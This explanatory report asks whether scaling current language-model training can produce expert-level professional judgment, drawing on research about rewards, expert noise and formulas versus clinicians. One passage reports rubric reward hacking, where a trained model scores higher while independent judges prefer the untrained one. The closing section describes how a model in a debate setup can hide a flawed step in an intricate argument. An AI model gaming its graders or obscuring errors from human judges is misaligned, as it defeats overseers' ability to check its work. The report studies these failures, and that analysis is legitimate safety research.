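# Can scaling current language-model training produce reliable professional judgment?

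## How language models are trained today, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build and sell these models for programming, research and office work, where their results are very uneven. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The same month, Hong tested six models on ordinary tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

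Hong, Burnham and Bye found in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that models do worse on open-ended tasks than on clearly defined ones. Open-ended work calls for professional judgment, which means deciding well in one's field when no rule or answer key settles the choice. Such decisions include which problem to tackle, what matters most, what to trust, and when to stop or ask. The dispute is over whether companies can produce this judgment by doing more of the training that led to the proof.

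### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word slightly more probable. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the correct word. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5 describes the training data as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Scaling at this stage means using more text, more weights, and the computing power needed to fit the weights to the text.

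As the computing power used in training increases, a language model's prediction error on text it has not seen falls regularly enough to plan around. The relationship is roughly a power law, error = a × C^k, where C is computing power and k is a small negative number. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, call this the weak scaling hypothesis. The strong hypothesis is that new abilities appear as the error falls. They regard the weak version as testable but uninteresting, and the strong version as important but untestable, since its supporters don't specify which abilities will appear or when. People who argue that scaling will produce professional judgment do specify the ability, but they usually don't say when it will appear.

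A newly pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a request well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes it better at answering. People compare several answers to the same request and mark the best one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model rates highly, because no company could pay people to rate every answer produced in training. Scaling this method means using more comparisons, better-qualified raters and more training against the predicted ratings. The predicted rating is a proxy reward, a score used in place of the quality people want, and it matches that quality imperfectly.

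A program can rate some kinds of work. Raschka explains in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that a reward counts as verifiable when a deterministic procedure can label an answer correct, typically in mathematics and code. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that build training tasks, give the example of a model that edits code to fix a bug and a grader that runs the software project's tests. No human has to understand the solution. OpenAI released its model's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard many optimization problems are even to approximate, with a certificate for the proof-checking language Lean. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human had yet understood the proof.

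Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at the bug and 4 pass. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.25. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a method that weights each attempt by its distance from that average, before some rescaling. Training therefore pushes the model toward each passing attempt with a strength of 0.75 and away from each failing one with a strength of 0.25. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every distance is zero and the model learns nothing from them. This is why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time.

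So the method needs a model that already succeeds now and then, and much of what it does is make the model use successful approaches more often. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared one model's solutions before and after training on mathematics, with 16 answers to each of 240 questions. After training, the model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24. Only 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from the earlier model's answers to the same question, and the earlier model might have used some of those strategies in a larger sample.

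Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2025), described verifiable rewards as the major new stage of training in 2025. He observed that models practising on tasks with these rewards develop strategies on their own that look to people like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. Besides computing power and the number of tasks, companies can also scale how long a model reasons before it answers. Khatri and colleagues allowed about 12,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning in most of their experiments and found that their predictions still held with a limit of 32,768. They also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning on its model o3 as on o1. Barber and Denain's interviewees said tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000 each, and the startup Mechanize estimates that a laboratory then spends around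 $2,400 in computing power on each one.

Much office work has no automated tests. Even in programming, one researcher told Barber and Denain, some solutions that pass the tests make better engineering trade-offs than others. Developers currently address this with rubric rewards. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted. A grader, usually another language model, marks the work against each criterion and combines the marks into a single score. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), rubrics extend training to open-ended tasks but make it depend heavily on the quality of the grader. Rubrics also help where an automatic check exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports work in which combining rubric rewards with rewards from automatic checks did better than using either alone. To scale this stage, a company writes rubrics for more tasks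 in more professions and pays for stronger graders.

### What counts as more of the same

Current training here means pretraining followed by reinforcement learning on human ratings, automatic checks and rubrics, with ever more computing power and tasks. Without this definition, almost any future success could count as proof either that scaling was enough or that something new was necessary.

In this report, current language-model training includes rubric rewards. Laboratories already use them, and extending them from slide decks to legal memos changes the subject matter but not the method. Current training also includes better engineering of the same process. It includes turning records of customers' sessions into practice tasks for a company's next model, since that model still learns everything before its release.

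A model that keeps notes between jobs is a borderline case, and something close to it is on sale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a setting in which the model, after reaching the limit on how much text it can take in at once, keeps notes and can search its earlier work, including test results that the notes left out. If the model carried such notes from one client's job to the next, it would do the second job better because of the first, which looks a lot like learning from experience. However, its weights would be unchanged since release, and any skill at taking useful notes would have come from current training. People can reasonably classify this either way, so a forecast about judgment should specify whether it allows notes.

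This report does not count continual learning as part of current training. In continual learning, a model keeps updating its own weights from its daily work after its main training is over, so that it makes lasting improvements from experience. If such a model matched experienced professionals next year, that would be a major advance, but it would not show whether current training could have done the same.

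### Three senses of "ceiling"

The level at issue is the senior standard, meaning work that an experienced practitioner would accept from a trusted colleague without redoing it. A ceiling is a level below the senior standard that current training does not pass. People use the word for three different things:

a) Quality levels off, whatever anyone spends.

b) Quality keeps rising, but each gain costs several times the last.

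c) The people or graders who supply the training signal cap the quality.

Khatri and colleagues offer the clearest picture of levelling off. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, to an S-shaped curve in computing power C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share solved at the start, and A is the limit the curve approaches. C_mid is the computing power that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. If B is 1, nine times C_mid brings nine tenths of the gain, and any further computing power can add at most the last tenth. The curve fit well enough to predict the later part of a very long training run from its earlier part.

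The limit A is specific to each training recipe, so it is not a ceiling in sense (a). The equation holds for a fixed model and fixed training data. When the team switched to more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, A rose from 0.52 to 0.61, and it also rose with a larger model. A ceiling in sense (a) would have to remain despite larger models, new data and every fix of that kind. It would also have to apply to judgment, whereas these curves come from problems with checkable answers.

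Sense (b) follows from the power law for prediction error. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite exponents between −0.07 and −0.35, depending on the task. At −0.35, cutting the error by a tenth takes about 1.35 times the computing power. At −0.07 it takes about 4.5 times, and three such cuts in a row take about 90 times. The error never stops falling, but somebody runs out of money. (These exponents describe prediction error. A gain in judgment could be cheaper or dearer.)

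Senses (a) and (b) are hard to tell apart during a training run. Cheng and colleagues derive two curves for reinforcement learning from the same underlying process, one that levels off and one that rises by a constant amount each time computing power is multiplied by a given factor. Both are approximations that hold only over a limited range. The second curve must also flatten eventually, because no model can solve more than 100% of a set of problems.

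Evidence for sense (c) looks different, because the score can keep improving while the work does not. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges who applied the rubric preferred the model after training, while judges who compared the answers without a rubric preferred the model before training. A stronger grader did not remove the disagreement, because the rubric omitted important kinds of failure. The gains were concentrated in criteria about whether something is present, such as completeness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* argues, by contrast, that training is robust to erroneous rewards. The two findings are compatible if they concern different kinds of error, since a grader's random mistakes can average out over thousands of attempts, but a flaw the rubric omits is never penalized.

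Someone can accept one of these ceilings and reject another. For example, a law firm might train a model to write advice memos, with second-year associates grading them against a checklist. After some months, the memos satisfy nearly every item, but the senior partners still rewrite them. The lawyer in charge may well accept a ceiling in sense (c), because the associates can't reward what they don't notice. She can also reject a ceiling in sense (a), because she expects the memos to improve once the partners do the grading. Whether she accepts (b) depends on what an hour of a partner's time costs and how many thousands of hours the next improvement needs.

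### The two claims

One camp claims that current training will bring models to the senior standard of professional judgment. On this view, judgment is another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, and more computing power, more varied tasks and better rubrics will be enough to produce it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* suggests that this may be true of "research taste", the sense of which problems and results matter. People in this camp can concede that each gain will cost more than the one before, but they deny that the cost will become prohibitive, or the graders inadequate, before models reach the standard.

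The other camp claims that current training will not produce reliable professional judgment. Its members hold that on decisions without an answer key, models will level off below experienced professionals, however much computing power and however many rubrics go into training, and that getting further will take a different way of learning or a different kind of model. Their view is compatible with scores continuing to rise and with models surpassing every human on tasks where someone can write down a check. Anthropic considers such a plateau unlikely but allows that the judgment that distinguishes a great researcher might be "a capability that cannot come from scaling up training inputs".

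## What professional judgment is, and how reliable experienced people are

Both camps measure models against experienced professionals. That standard is more demanding for some decisions than for others, because experienced people are excellent at some and close to guessing at others.

### Judgment, knowledge, execution, calibration and taste

A junior lawyer may know the law on force majeure clauses, which excuse a party from a contract when something like a war or a flood intervenes, and be able to draft one without a mistake. *The training crisis* (Roberts and Wilkins, 2026) describes a further ability, developed over years of practice, to tell whether such a clause suits a particular deal and the other party. No statute settles that question, so the lawyer has to decide it herself.

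A single piece of work can require both skilled execution and judgment. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two in the spreadsheets that financial analysts build to value companies. Skilled execution includes making the balance sheet balance and matching the past figures to the company's accounts. But the analyst also has to judge how fast to assume revenue will grow and how heavily to discount future cash for risk, and competent analysts make different choices.

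A person is well calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy, so that about 80% of the things they call 80% likely happen. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers with a case heading for trial what minimum result they would count as a win and how likely they were to get it. Their average confidence was 64%, and 57% of them reached their goal. An adviser who had given each case a 57% chance would have been well calibrated, but wouldn't have helped a client decide whether to settle, because strong and weak cases would have got the same number. Calibration helps a person know when to check or ask, but it isn't enough for deciding what to do.

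Taste is the ability to recognize good work, ideally before other people do. A researcher with taste can look at two proposals and pick the better one. Judgment also takes circumstances into account. If the better proposal needs a machine the laboratory doesn't own, the right decision may be to fund the other. People often don't distinguish between the two, as when Anthropic names "research taste and judgment" as an area where people still have the advantage.

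### The ladder of seniority

Anthropic describes how its employees' work changes as they gain experience. Early on, they carry out tasks someone else has specified, such as "The export button isn't working, please fix it." Later, they receive a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on, for example when choosing what a team should build next quarter. The company reports that in engineering, Claude can now work out the method when a person supplies the goal, but large gaps remain in choosing goals.

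Tasks higher on this ladder leave more open, but they don't necessarily need more judgment. The person fixing the export button may discover that the export has been leaving out some customers' records for a year. She then has to decide whether to fix the button and close the ticket or to stop and tell someone, although nobody assigned her that decision. So a worker, human or not, can fail on judgment even at the bottom of the ladder, and a test made up of well-specified tasks can detect the failure if the tasks contain something worth noticing.

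### The definition in law, medicine and research

A plaintiff has been offered $100,000 to settle, and her lawyer estimates that she has a 40% chance of winning $500,000 at trial. A trial is worth $200,000 to her on average before costs, but she has a 60% chance of getting nothing. Whether she should accept the offer depends on the costs, how much risk she can bear and how far she should trust the 40% estimate. The lawyer uses judgment to advise her, but she makes the final choice.

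Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008), in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, studied 2,054 Californian cases that went to trial or arbitration after settlement talks failed. They counted refusing an offer as an error if the party then did no better. By that measure, the plaintiff above makes an error whenever she loses, which happens six times in ten, even if refusing was sensible. A single verdict is therefore poor evidence about a lawyer's advice, though verdicts over hundreds of cases are fair evidence.

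In the definition, "no rule or answer key" has to mean none at the time of the decision, because in medicine the answer may arrive later. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) describe a study of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. The test soon provides an answer, but the nurse has to decide whether to call a doctor before she has it.

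The boundary between following rules and using judgment can also move. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it (an example of tacit knowledge), but researchers asked them about particular incidents, listed the signs and helped turn the list into a training course. A new nurse who works from that list is partly following a rule where earlier nurses used judgment.

Anthropic counts three things as judgment in research: picking important problems, knowing which findings to believe, and seeing when to abandon an approach. Some of these choices can be checked much sooner than others. A researcher who distrusts a result can often rerun the experiment within a week, but a team that spends a year on one problem never learns what it would have achieved on another. Choosing a problem fits the definition of judgment well, but there may never be an answer to grade the choice against, so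 other researchers' opinions may be the only evidence available.

### What reliability means

People who rely on a colleague's work care about how often it meets the senior standard, how bad the failures are, and whether the colleague flags them.

Suppose two associates, Ana and Ben, each write a hundred memos, and a partner would accept ninety from each. Ana attaches a warning to eight of her ten bad memos, and Ben flags nothing. The partner can rework Ana's eight, which leaves two bad memos he doesn't know about. To find Ben's ten, he has to reread all hundred, and a trusted colleague should save him that work. This assumes that Ana doesn't also flag her good memos. If she flagged everything, the partner would have to reread all of hers too.

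Experience does not guarantee good flagging. Among the civil lawyers in the study by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, those who put their chances above 75% had an average confidence of 81% and reached their goals 63% of the time. Lawyers with more than ten years of practice were no better calibrated than the rest. Nor did it help to have lawyers list reasons why they might fail before they gave their estimate. (Years of practice is a crude measure. The researchers did not ask how many similar cases each lawyer had handled.)

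The usual way to account for severity is to multiply the probability of a failure by its average cost, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) does for violations by AI systems. In the lawsuits that Kiser and colleagues studied, plaintiffs made errors in 61.2% of cases, at an average cost of $43,100, while defendants made them in 24.3%, at an average cost of $1,140,000. The average loss per case was therefore about $26,400 for plaintiffs and $277,300 for defendants, roughly ten times as much even though defendants made errors less often. The sample leaves out every dispute that settled, so these are not error rates for legal advice in general.

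Even this product can mislead when a few failures are catastrophic. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) exclude it from their overall reliability score for AI agents and treat any worsening in it as a separate matter. They worry that an average would make an agent look acceptable even if it behaved safely 99% of the time and did catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

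### The arithmetic of long jobs

Suppose a job takes twenty decisions, all of which have to be right, and a worker gets each one right 98% of the time. If the decisions are independent, the worker will get the whole job right about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). To get the whole job right 95% of the time, the worker would have to get each decision right about 99.74% of the time, which means making one error in about 390 decisions instead of one in 50.

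If a reviewer corrects half the errors without introducing new ones, the error rate per decision falls from 2% to 1%, and the chance of getting 20 independent decisions all right rises from about 67% (0.98²⁰) to about 82% (0.99²⁰).

| Each decision right before review | Share of errors the reviewer catches | Whole job right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 98% | none | 67% |
| 98% | a third | 76% |
| 98% | half | 82% |
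| 98% | 87% | 95% |
| 99.74% | none | 95% |

Catching half of the errors is a fairly strong assumption. Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them. Skilled engineers had already missed these bugs, so that figure isn't a catch rate for errors in general, and the reviewer may do better on ordinary ones.

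Errors in real work cluster, contrary to the independence assumption. If the worker misunderstands what the client wants, most of her later decisions will be wrong too. In the extreme case, she gets all twenty decisions right in 98% of jobs and all twenty wrong in the other 2%. Each decision is still right 98% of the time, but far more jobs are perfect than the formula predicts.

The formula also treats every decision as equally hard. If a job has nineteen routine decisions that never go wrong and one hard decision that goes right 60% of the time, the average is still 98%. But the job comes out right only 60% of the time, and extra care with the routine decisions won't help. I expect much professional work to be closer to this than to twenty equally hard decisions.

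Reviewers can also miss the same errors as each other. If a second reviewer independently caught half of the remaining errors, the 82% would rise to 90%. But if both reviewers trained at the same firm and overlook the same things, the second catches nothing more and the figure stays at 82%. The same can happen when one copy of a model checks another's work. The formula also ignores that good professionals notice and repair some of their own mistakes partway through, so it understates their reliability.

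### When experience produces skill

Kahneman spent much of his career showing how badly experts' intuitions can fail. Klein studied commanders of firefighting crews, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would play out, and acted on it successfully. The two expected to disagree about expert intuition and found that they mostly didn't. Kahneman and Klein conclude that an intuition deserves trust under two conditions:

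a) The environment is regular enough to offer valid cues.

b) The person has had long practice in it, with feedback that is rapid and unequivocal.

A burning building probably gives signs before it collapses, and a commander who has seen many fires can learn them. Public information about a company gives no such signs of where its share price will go, because the price would already reflect them. A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker meets the condition because good bets pay off over time, even though any one of them can lose.

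People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he spread the infection and made his own predictions come true.

Kahneman and Klein also draw on a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found real expertise among test pilots, livestock judges, accountants and insurance analysts, and poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be very good with accounts receivable and much less good at detecting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is typical, and that neither professionals nor observers can easily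 tell where it ends. Confidence is a poor guide, because an unfounded intuition can feel the same as a skilled one. It is therefore risky to treat a "senior lawyer's judgment" as a single ability that a model either has or lacks.

### How far experts disagree

If experienced people are accurate, they should give similar answers to the same case. In an interview in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman describes testing this at an insurance company. About fifty specialists set premiums for realistic, routine cases in which financial firms wanted insurance against fraud. For each pair of specialists, he divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two.

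*How noisy is your company?* (2021), a strategy+business review of the book *Noise* by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, reports that the median difference between two underwriters' quotes was 55% of their average. For the company's claims adjusters, it was 43%. If one underwriter quotes $100,000, a 55% difference puts the other's quote at about $176,000. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments. The median answer was 10%, which would put the second quote near $110,500.

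Shanteau had listed insurance analysts among the professions with real expertise. Both findings can be true. An underwriter who prices fraud cover may wait years for a claim, and most policies never produce one, so she gets little of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein say expertise requires. She may be much better at other parts of the job.

Discussion doesn't always help experts agree. In *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, seven experts estimated the disease risks of releasing animals for conservation. Their best guesses differed by an average of 94% to 151%, depending on the disease. After a second round, they disagreed more on nine of the twenty quantities and less on seven.

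Skilled professionals can still disagree. Lu and colleagues graded different professional analysts' valuations of the same company against each other. The median score was 0.33, meaning a third of the compared quantities fell within the usual tolerances. None of the 14 share-price comparisons based on the same year's accounts came within 10%. Yet when 55 people built valuations for the same research, senior analysts averaged 88.3 points out of 100, junior analysts 66.0 and finance students 43.2.

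The two results are consistent because the second test gave credit for assumptions anywhere within the range that professionals use. Senior analysts reliably produce a valuation that their peers would find defensible, a skill that students mostly lack. But a defensible valuation can still be wrong, because a whole profession can misjudge what a company is worth. This range also matters for the senior standard, under which a colleague accepts the work without redoing it. If accepting the work meant that the colleague would have reached the same number, most senior analysts would fail when judged by each other.

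A test of executive decisions shows a similar mixture. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) had experts write answers to 33 business problems and other experts grade them blind, and 92.4% of the answers passed. But two experts ranking the same answers agreed only modestly, with a rank correlation of 0.34. Ignoring ties, they ordered a given pair the same way about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The pass rate also somewhat overstates the experts' performance, because the people who wrote the answers had written the grading checklists.

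Research taste is less reliable. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, analysed 239,521 ratings of published biomedical papers by 12,649 specialists. In their most detailed model, differences between judges explained 61% of the variation in ratings, while differences between papers and journals explained 7%. Some of the judges' share came from how harshly they rated, but most came from how much weight they gave to qualities such as novelty.

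These specialists chose which papers to recommend, and the lowest available rating was "Good". The study therefore shows that experts disagree about which good papers are exceptional. They may agree much more about which papers are wrong.

### Forecasts by political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting predictions from economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Collins explains that a typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The expert divided ten points among them according to how likely each seemed.

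In a study that Gardner and Tetlock summarize in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), about 280 experts made some 28,000 predictions. On average, they did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Experts who drew on many kinds of evidence and doubted themselves beat chance by a modest margin, while those who applied one big idea everywhere, and were most confident in it, did worse than chance. The second group did especially badly on long-term forecasts within their own field, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*.

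Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, concludes from the study that experts predict badly but still better than others, though people often cite it as proof that expertise is worthless. Kahneman and Klein attribute the experts' poor results to the task, because they think nobody can foresee large historical developments far ahead. The record of weather forecasters supports this explanation. Gardner and Tetlock rank them among the best-calibrated professionals, and attribute their calibration to making explicit predictions and soon learning whether they were right. Beyond about a week, the same forecasters do no better than chance.

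### Demanding targets and weak ones

Experienced people set a high standard for a model when the situation offers valid cues and they soon learn whether they were right. Recognizing a sick infant is the clearest example here, and the same reasoning applies to finding the fault in a running computer system and recognizing that a surprising result comes from a broken measurement. A model that misses what these people catch lacks a real ability, and disagreement among experts doesn't excuse the failure.

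Expert performance is a weak standard for long-range political forecasts, premiums on rare risks and fine distinctions among good papers. A model could match the average expert on these tasks without having much judgment. Its disagreement with one expert is even weaker evidence about its judgment, because a second expert would probably disagree with the first too.

When advising on whether to settle, a lawyer may be very good at noticing that a key document is missing from the file but poor at estimating the odds of each possible verdict. A fair comparison with a model would grade the two skills separately.

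Researchers mostly lack the feedback they would need to become reliable at deciding which problems deserve work, the top rung of Anthropic's ladder. The results take years, and nobody sees what the rejected projects would have produced. Some researchers may still be much better at it than others, and a long record of good choices is some evidence that they are. Anthropic reports large gaps between Claude and people on these decisions. The claim that models fall short matters most here, but the poor feedback also makes it hardest to check.

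## The argument that judgment breaks down into steps that can be checked

People who expect current training to reach the senior standard have to explain how a company can train a model on decisions that have no answer key. One explanation is that a large judgment consists of smaller ones, many of which a grader can check. Nobody can look up whether a client should accept a settlement offer. But a grader can check whether the lawyer's advice gives the odds of winning, includes the cost of a trial and considers how much the client can afford to lose. Written out, the argument runs:

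1. A good judgment splits into smaller judgments or criteria.
2. Each of these is easier to check than to produce.
3. Putting them back together loses little.
4. Training can optimize a model against the checks.
5. Therefore, more training of this kind will bring models to the senior standard.

The conclusion needs all four premises. The oldest evidence concerns the splitting, and it comes from psychologists who compared experts with simple arithmetic.

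### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies comparing two ways to predict something about a person, such as whether a patient will recover. In one, an expert reads the file and forms an overall impression. In the other, someone turns the file into numbers and a formula combines them. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) report that about 20 such studies were available to Meehl. After they corrected one that he had scored as a win for the experts, the formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them.

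The numbers that go into such a formula can themselves be judgments. In a 1941 study, psychiatric staff predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The researcher Wittman made the same predictions by adding up ratings on 30 items, some as impressionistic as the patient's type of character. Her scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, compared with 52% and 49% for the staff.

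Grove and Meehl also describe a much larger collection of 136 studies, on subjects including medical diagnosis, parole violations, success in training and bankruptcy. They counted one side as better only if the gap was at least about as large as 60% correct predictions against 50%. By that measure, the formula did better in 64 studies, the experts did better in 8, and the two were roughly even in the other 64. In most of the studies, the experts had all of the formula's information and more. The experts' experience made little difference, and the eight studies in which they did better had nothing obvious in common. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the formulas' average advantage in accuracy at about 10%.

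Fitting a formula usually takes a record of past outcomes, which many professional decisions lack. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested whether a formula fitted only to an expert's judgments could be more accurate than the expert. He used the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists, who had judged from 11 personality-test scores whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. Measured against the patients' actual diagnoses, 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologist whose ratings they were based on. When he built each formula from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, 72% were still more accurate.

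A formula can beat the person it copies because it is consistent. Psychologists get tired or distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on two days. Goldberg measured accuracy as a correlation with the true diagnosis, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and he used these equations:

accuracy of the formula = G × Rₑ

accuracy of the psychologist = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

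Rₑ is the accuracy of the best weighted sum of the test scores. G measures how closely the psychologist's weighted sum agrees with that best one, and Rₛ measures how closely the psychologist's actual ratings follow their own weighted sum. The C term covers any skill that a weighted sum can't express, such as noticing that two scores mean something different together than they do separately.

For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46 and Rₛ was 0.77. The formula's accuracy was therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist kept 77% of that, about 0.24, and gained roughly 0.05 from the last term, for a total of about 0.29, close to the measured average of 0.28. So these psychologists saw something in the profiles that the weighted sum missed, but it added less accuracy than their inconsistency took away.

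Averaging all 29 psychologists' ratings removed much of the inconsistency without discarding the extra skill. The pooled rating reached 0.35, slightly above the 0.33 of the formula built from it. If inconsistency is the main problem, averaging whole judgments may therefore work as well as splitting them into parts, and a company can have a model judge the same memo 29 times for very little money. Averaging would probably help a model less than it helped the psychologists, since 29 answers from one model share more errors than answers from 29 people.

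The weights hardly matter. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test in which Dawes and a colleague built 10,000 formulas for each task with random weights, fixing only whether each variable counted for or against. They also gave every variable the same weight, after putting all of them on a common scale. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome.

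| Task | Experts or students judging | Formula copied from the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling psychosis from neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
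| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges on all four tasks, and on three of them also beat weights that researchers had fitted to one group of people and tested on another. These results are encouraging for anyone who writes rubrics, because the person assigning the weights is usually guessing. But fitted weights did better than simple sums in Grove and Meehl's larger collection.

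### Choosing what to look at

Somebody still had to decide that grades and test scores belonged in the formula, as Dawes himself points out. He thinks experts are good at knowing what to look for and describing what they see, but bad at combining those observations. In one of his examples, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features and then rated how severe each case was. The severity ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. The features did predict survival once a formula combined them, but it took trained doctors to see them.

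Breaking a judgment into separate questions helped settle a dispute in Denver. In 1974 the city's police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they considered better at stopping a person from shooting back. Civil liberties groups objected that these bullets caused worse injuries, and each side found ballistics experts to support it. The researchers Hammond and Adelman separated the question of what a bullet should do from what each bullet does. Policymakers named three concerns: stopping power, serious injury and harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each one. With the three concerns weighted equally, the highest-scoring bullet was better at stopping people than the old one and less likely to injure them. The city council accepted it.

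That choice had no known correct answer, so the case supports premise 1 in the kind of situation that matters here. However, the arithmetic was trivial. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were worth considering, because every other bullet was worse than one of them in some respect and no better in the rest. Any sensible weights would have picked one of the eight. The hard part was seeing that two groups were arguing about different questions, and Hammond and Adelman did that without a formula.

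Language models partly weaken the objection about variables. In 1979 only a person could read a file and record whether a patient seemed withdrawn, but a model can now do this for thousands of files. An organization that makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, such as admissions or parole, can also choose the variables once and use them for years. Legal advice is different because the important fact changes from client to client, so a list of variables that suited the last fifty contracts may omit the clause that decides the next one.

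### Splitting harder questions

A more ambitious version of premise 1 covers reasoning as well as prediction. Factored cognition, a term the research nonprofit Ought popularized, means solving a problem through small questions that different people or models can answer separately. Someone who receives a hard question splits it into easier ones and passes those to others, who may split them again. If every question is split into five, four rounds of splitting produce 625 small questions. Nobody has to understand the whole problem, and a supervisor can check any answer without reading the other 624.

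Breaking a judgment into steps works only if the answers can be correctly recombined. Suppose a plaintiff's case depends on one witness, and there is an even chance that the jury will believe him. If it does, she has a 70% chance of winning and would get $600,000 if she wins. If it doesn't, she has a 10% chance and would get $100,000. Ignoring costs, her case is worth $215,000 on average. Now suppose her lawyer asks one assistant "How likely is she to win?" and another "How large an award would a jury consider fair?" The first answers 40%. The second averages the two kinds of jury and answers $350,000. Multiplying these gives $140,000, so an offer of $175,000 looks good when she should probably refuse it.

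Both assistants answered correctly. The lawyer should have asked the second one how much the plaintiff would get if she won. That amount is $537,500, because a jury that finds for her has probably believed the witness. To ask that, the lawyer would have had to notice that the witness affected both answers. Much of the judgment was therefore needed to divide the problem into questions, and checking the assistants' answers would not have revealed the mistake.

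Small errors can also build up without any step being clearly wrong. If a company's valuation is the product of ten estimates, and each is 3% too high, the result is 34% too high (1.03¹⁰ = 1.34). A reviewer who accepts anything within 5% would approve all ten estimates. An experienced analyst might reject the total at a glance, because she knows what similar companies sell for.

Premise 2 is most plausible when the thing to check is on the page. Confirming that a memo cites the right statute takes a minute, while finding the statute may have taken an hour. Confirming that the memo leaves out nothing important is much harder, because the reviewer has to think through the client's situation herself, which may take nearly as long as writing the memo did.

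Even when every step of an argument is written out, checking the steps may not reveal an error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, while studying debate as a way to supervise AI. In a debate, one model defends an answer and another attacks it in front of a human judge. To keep the judge's work manageable, the defender splits its argument into steps, and the critic picks one for the judge to examine. This works if a critic that can recognize a wrong answer can also find the faulty step in the argument for it. But a defender can build an argument so long and intricate that neither the models nor the judge can find that step.

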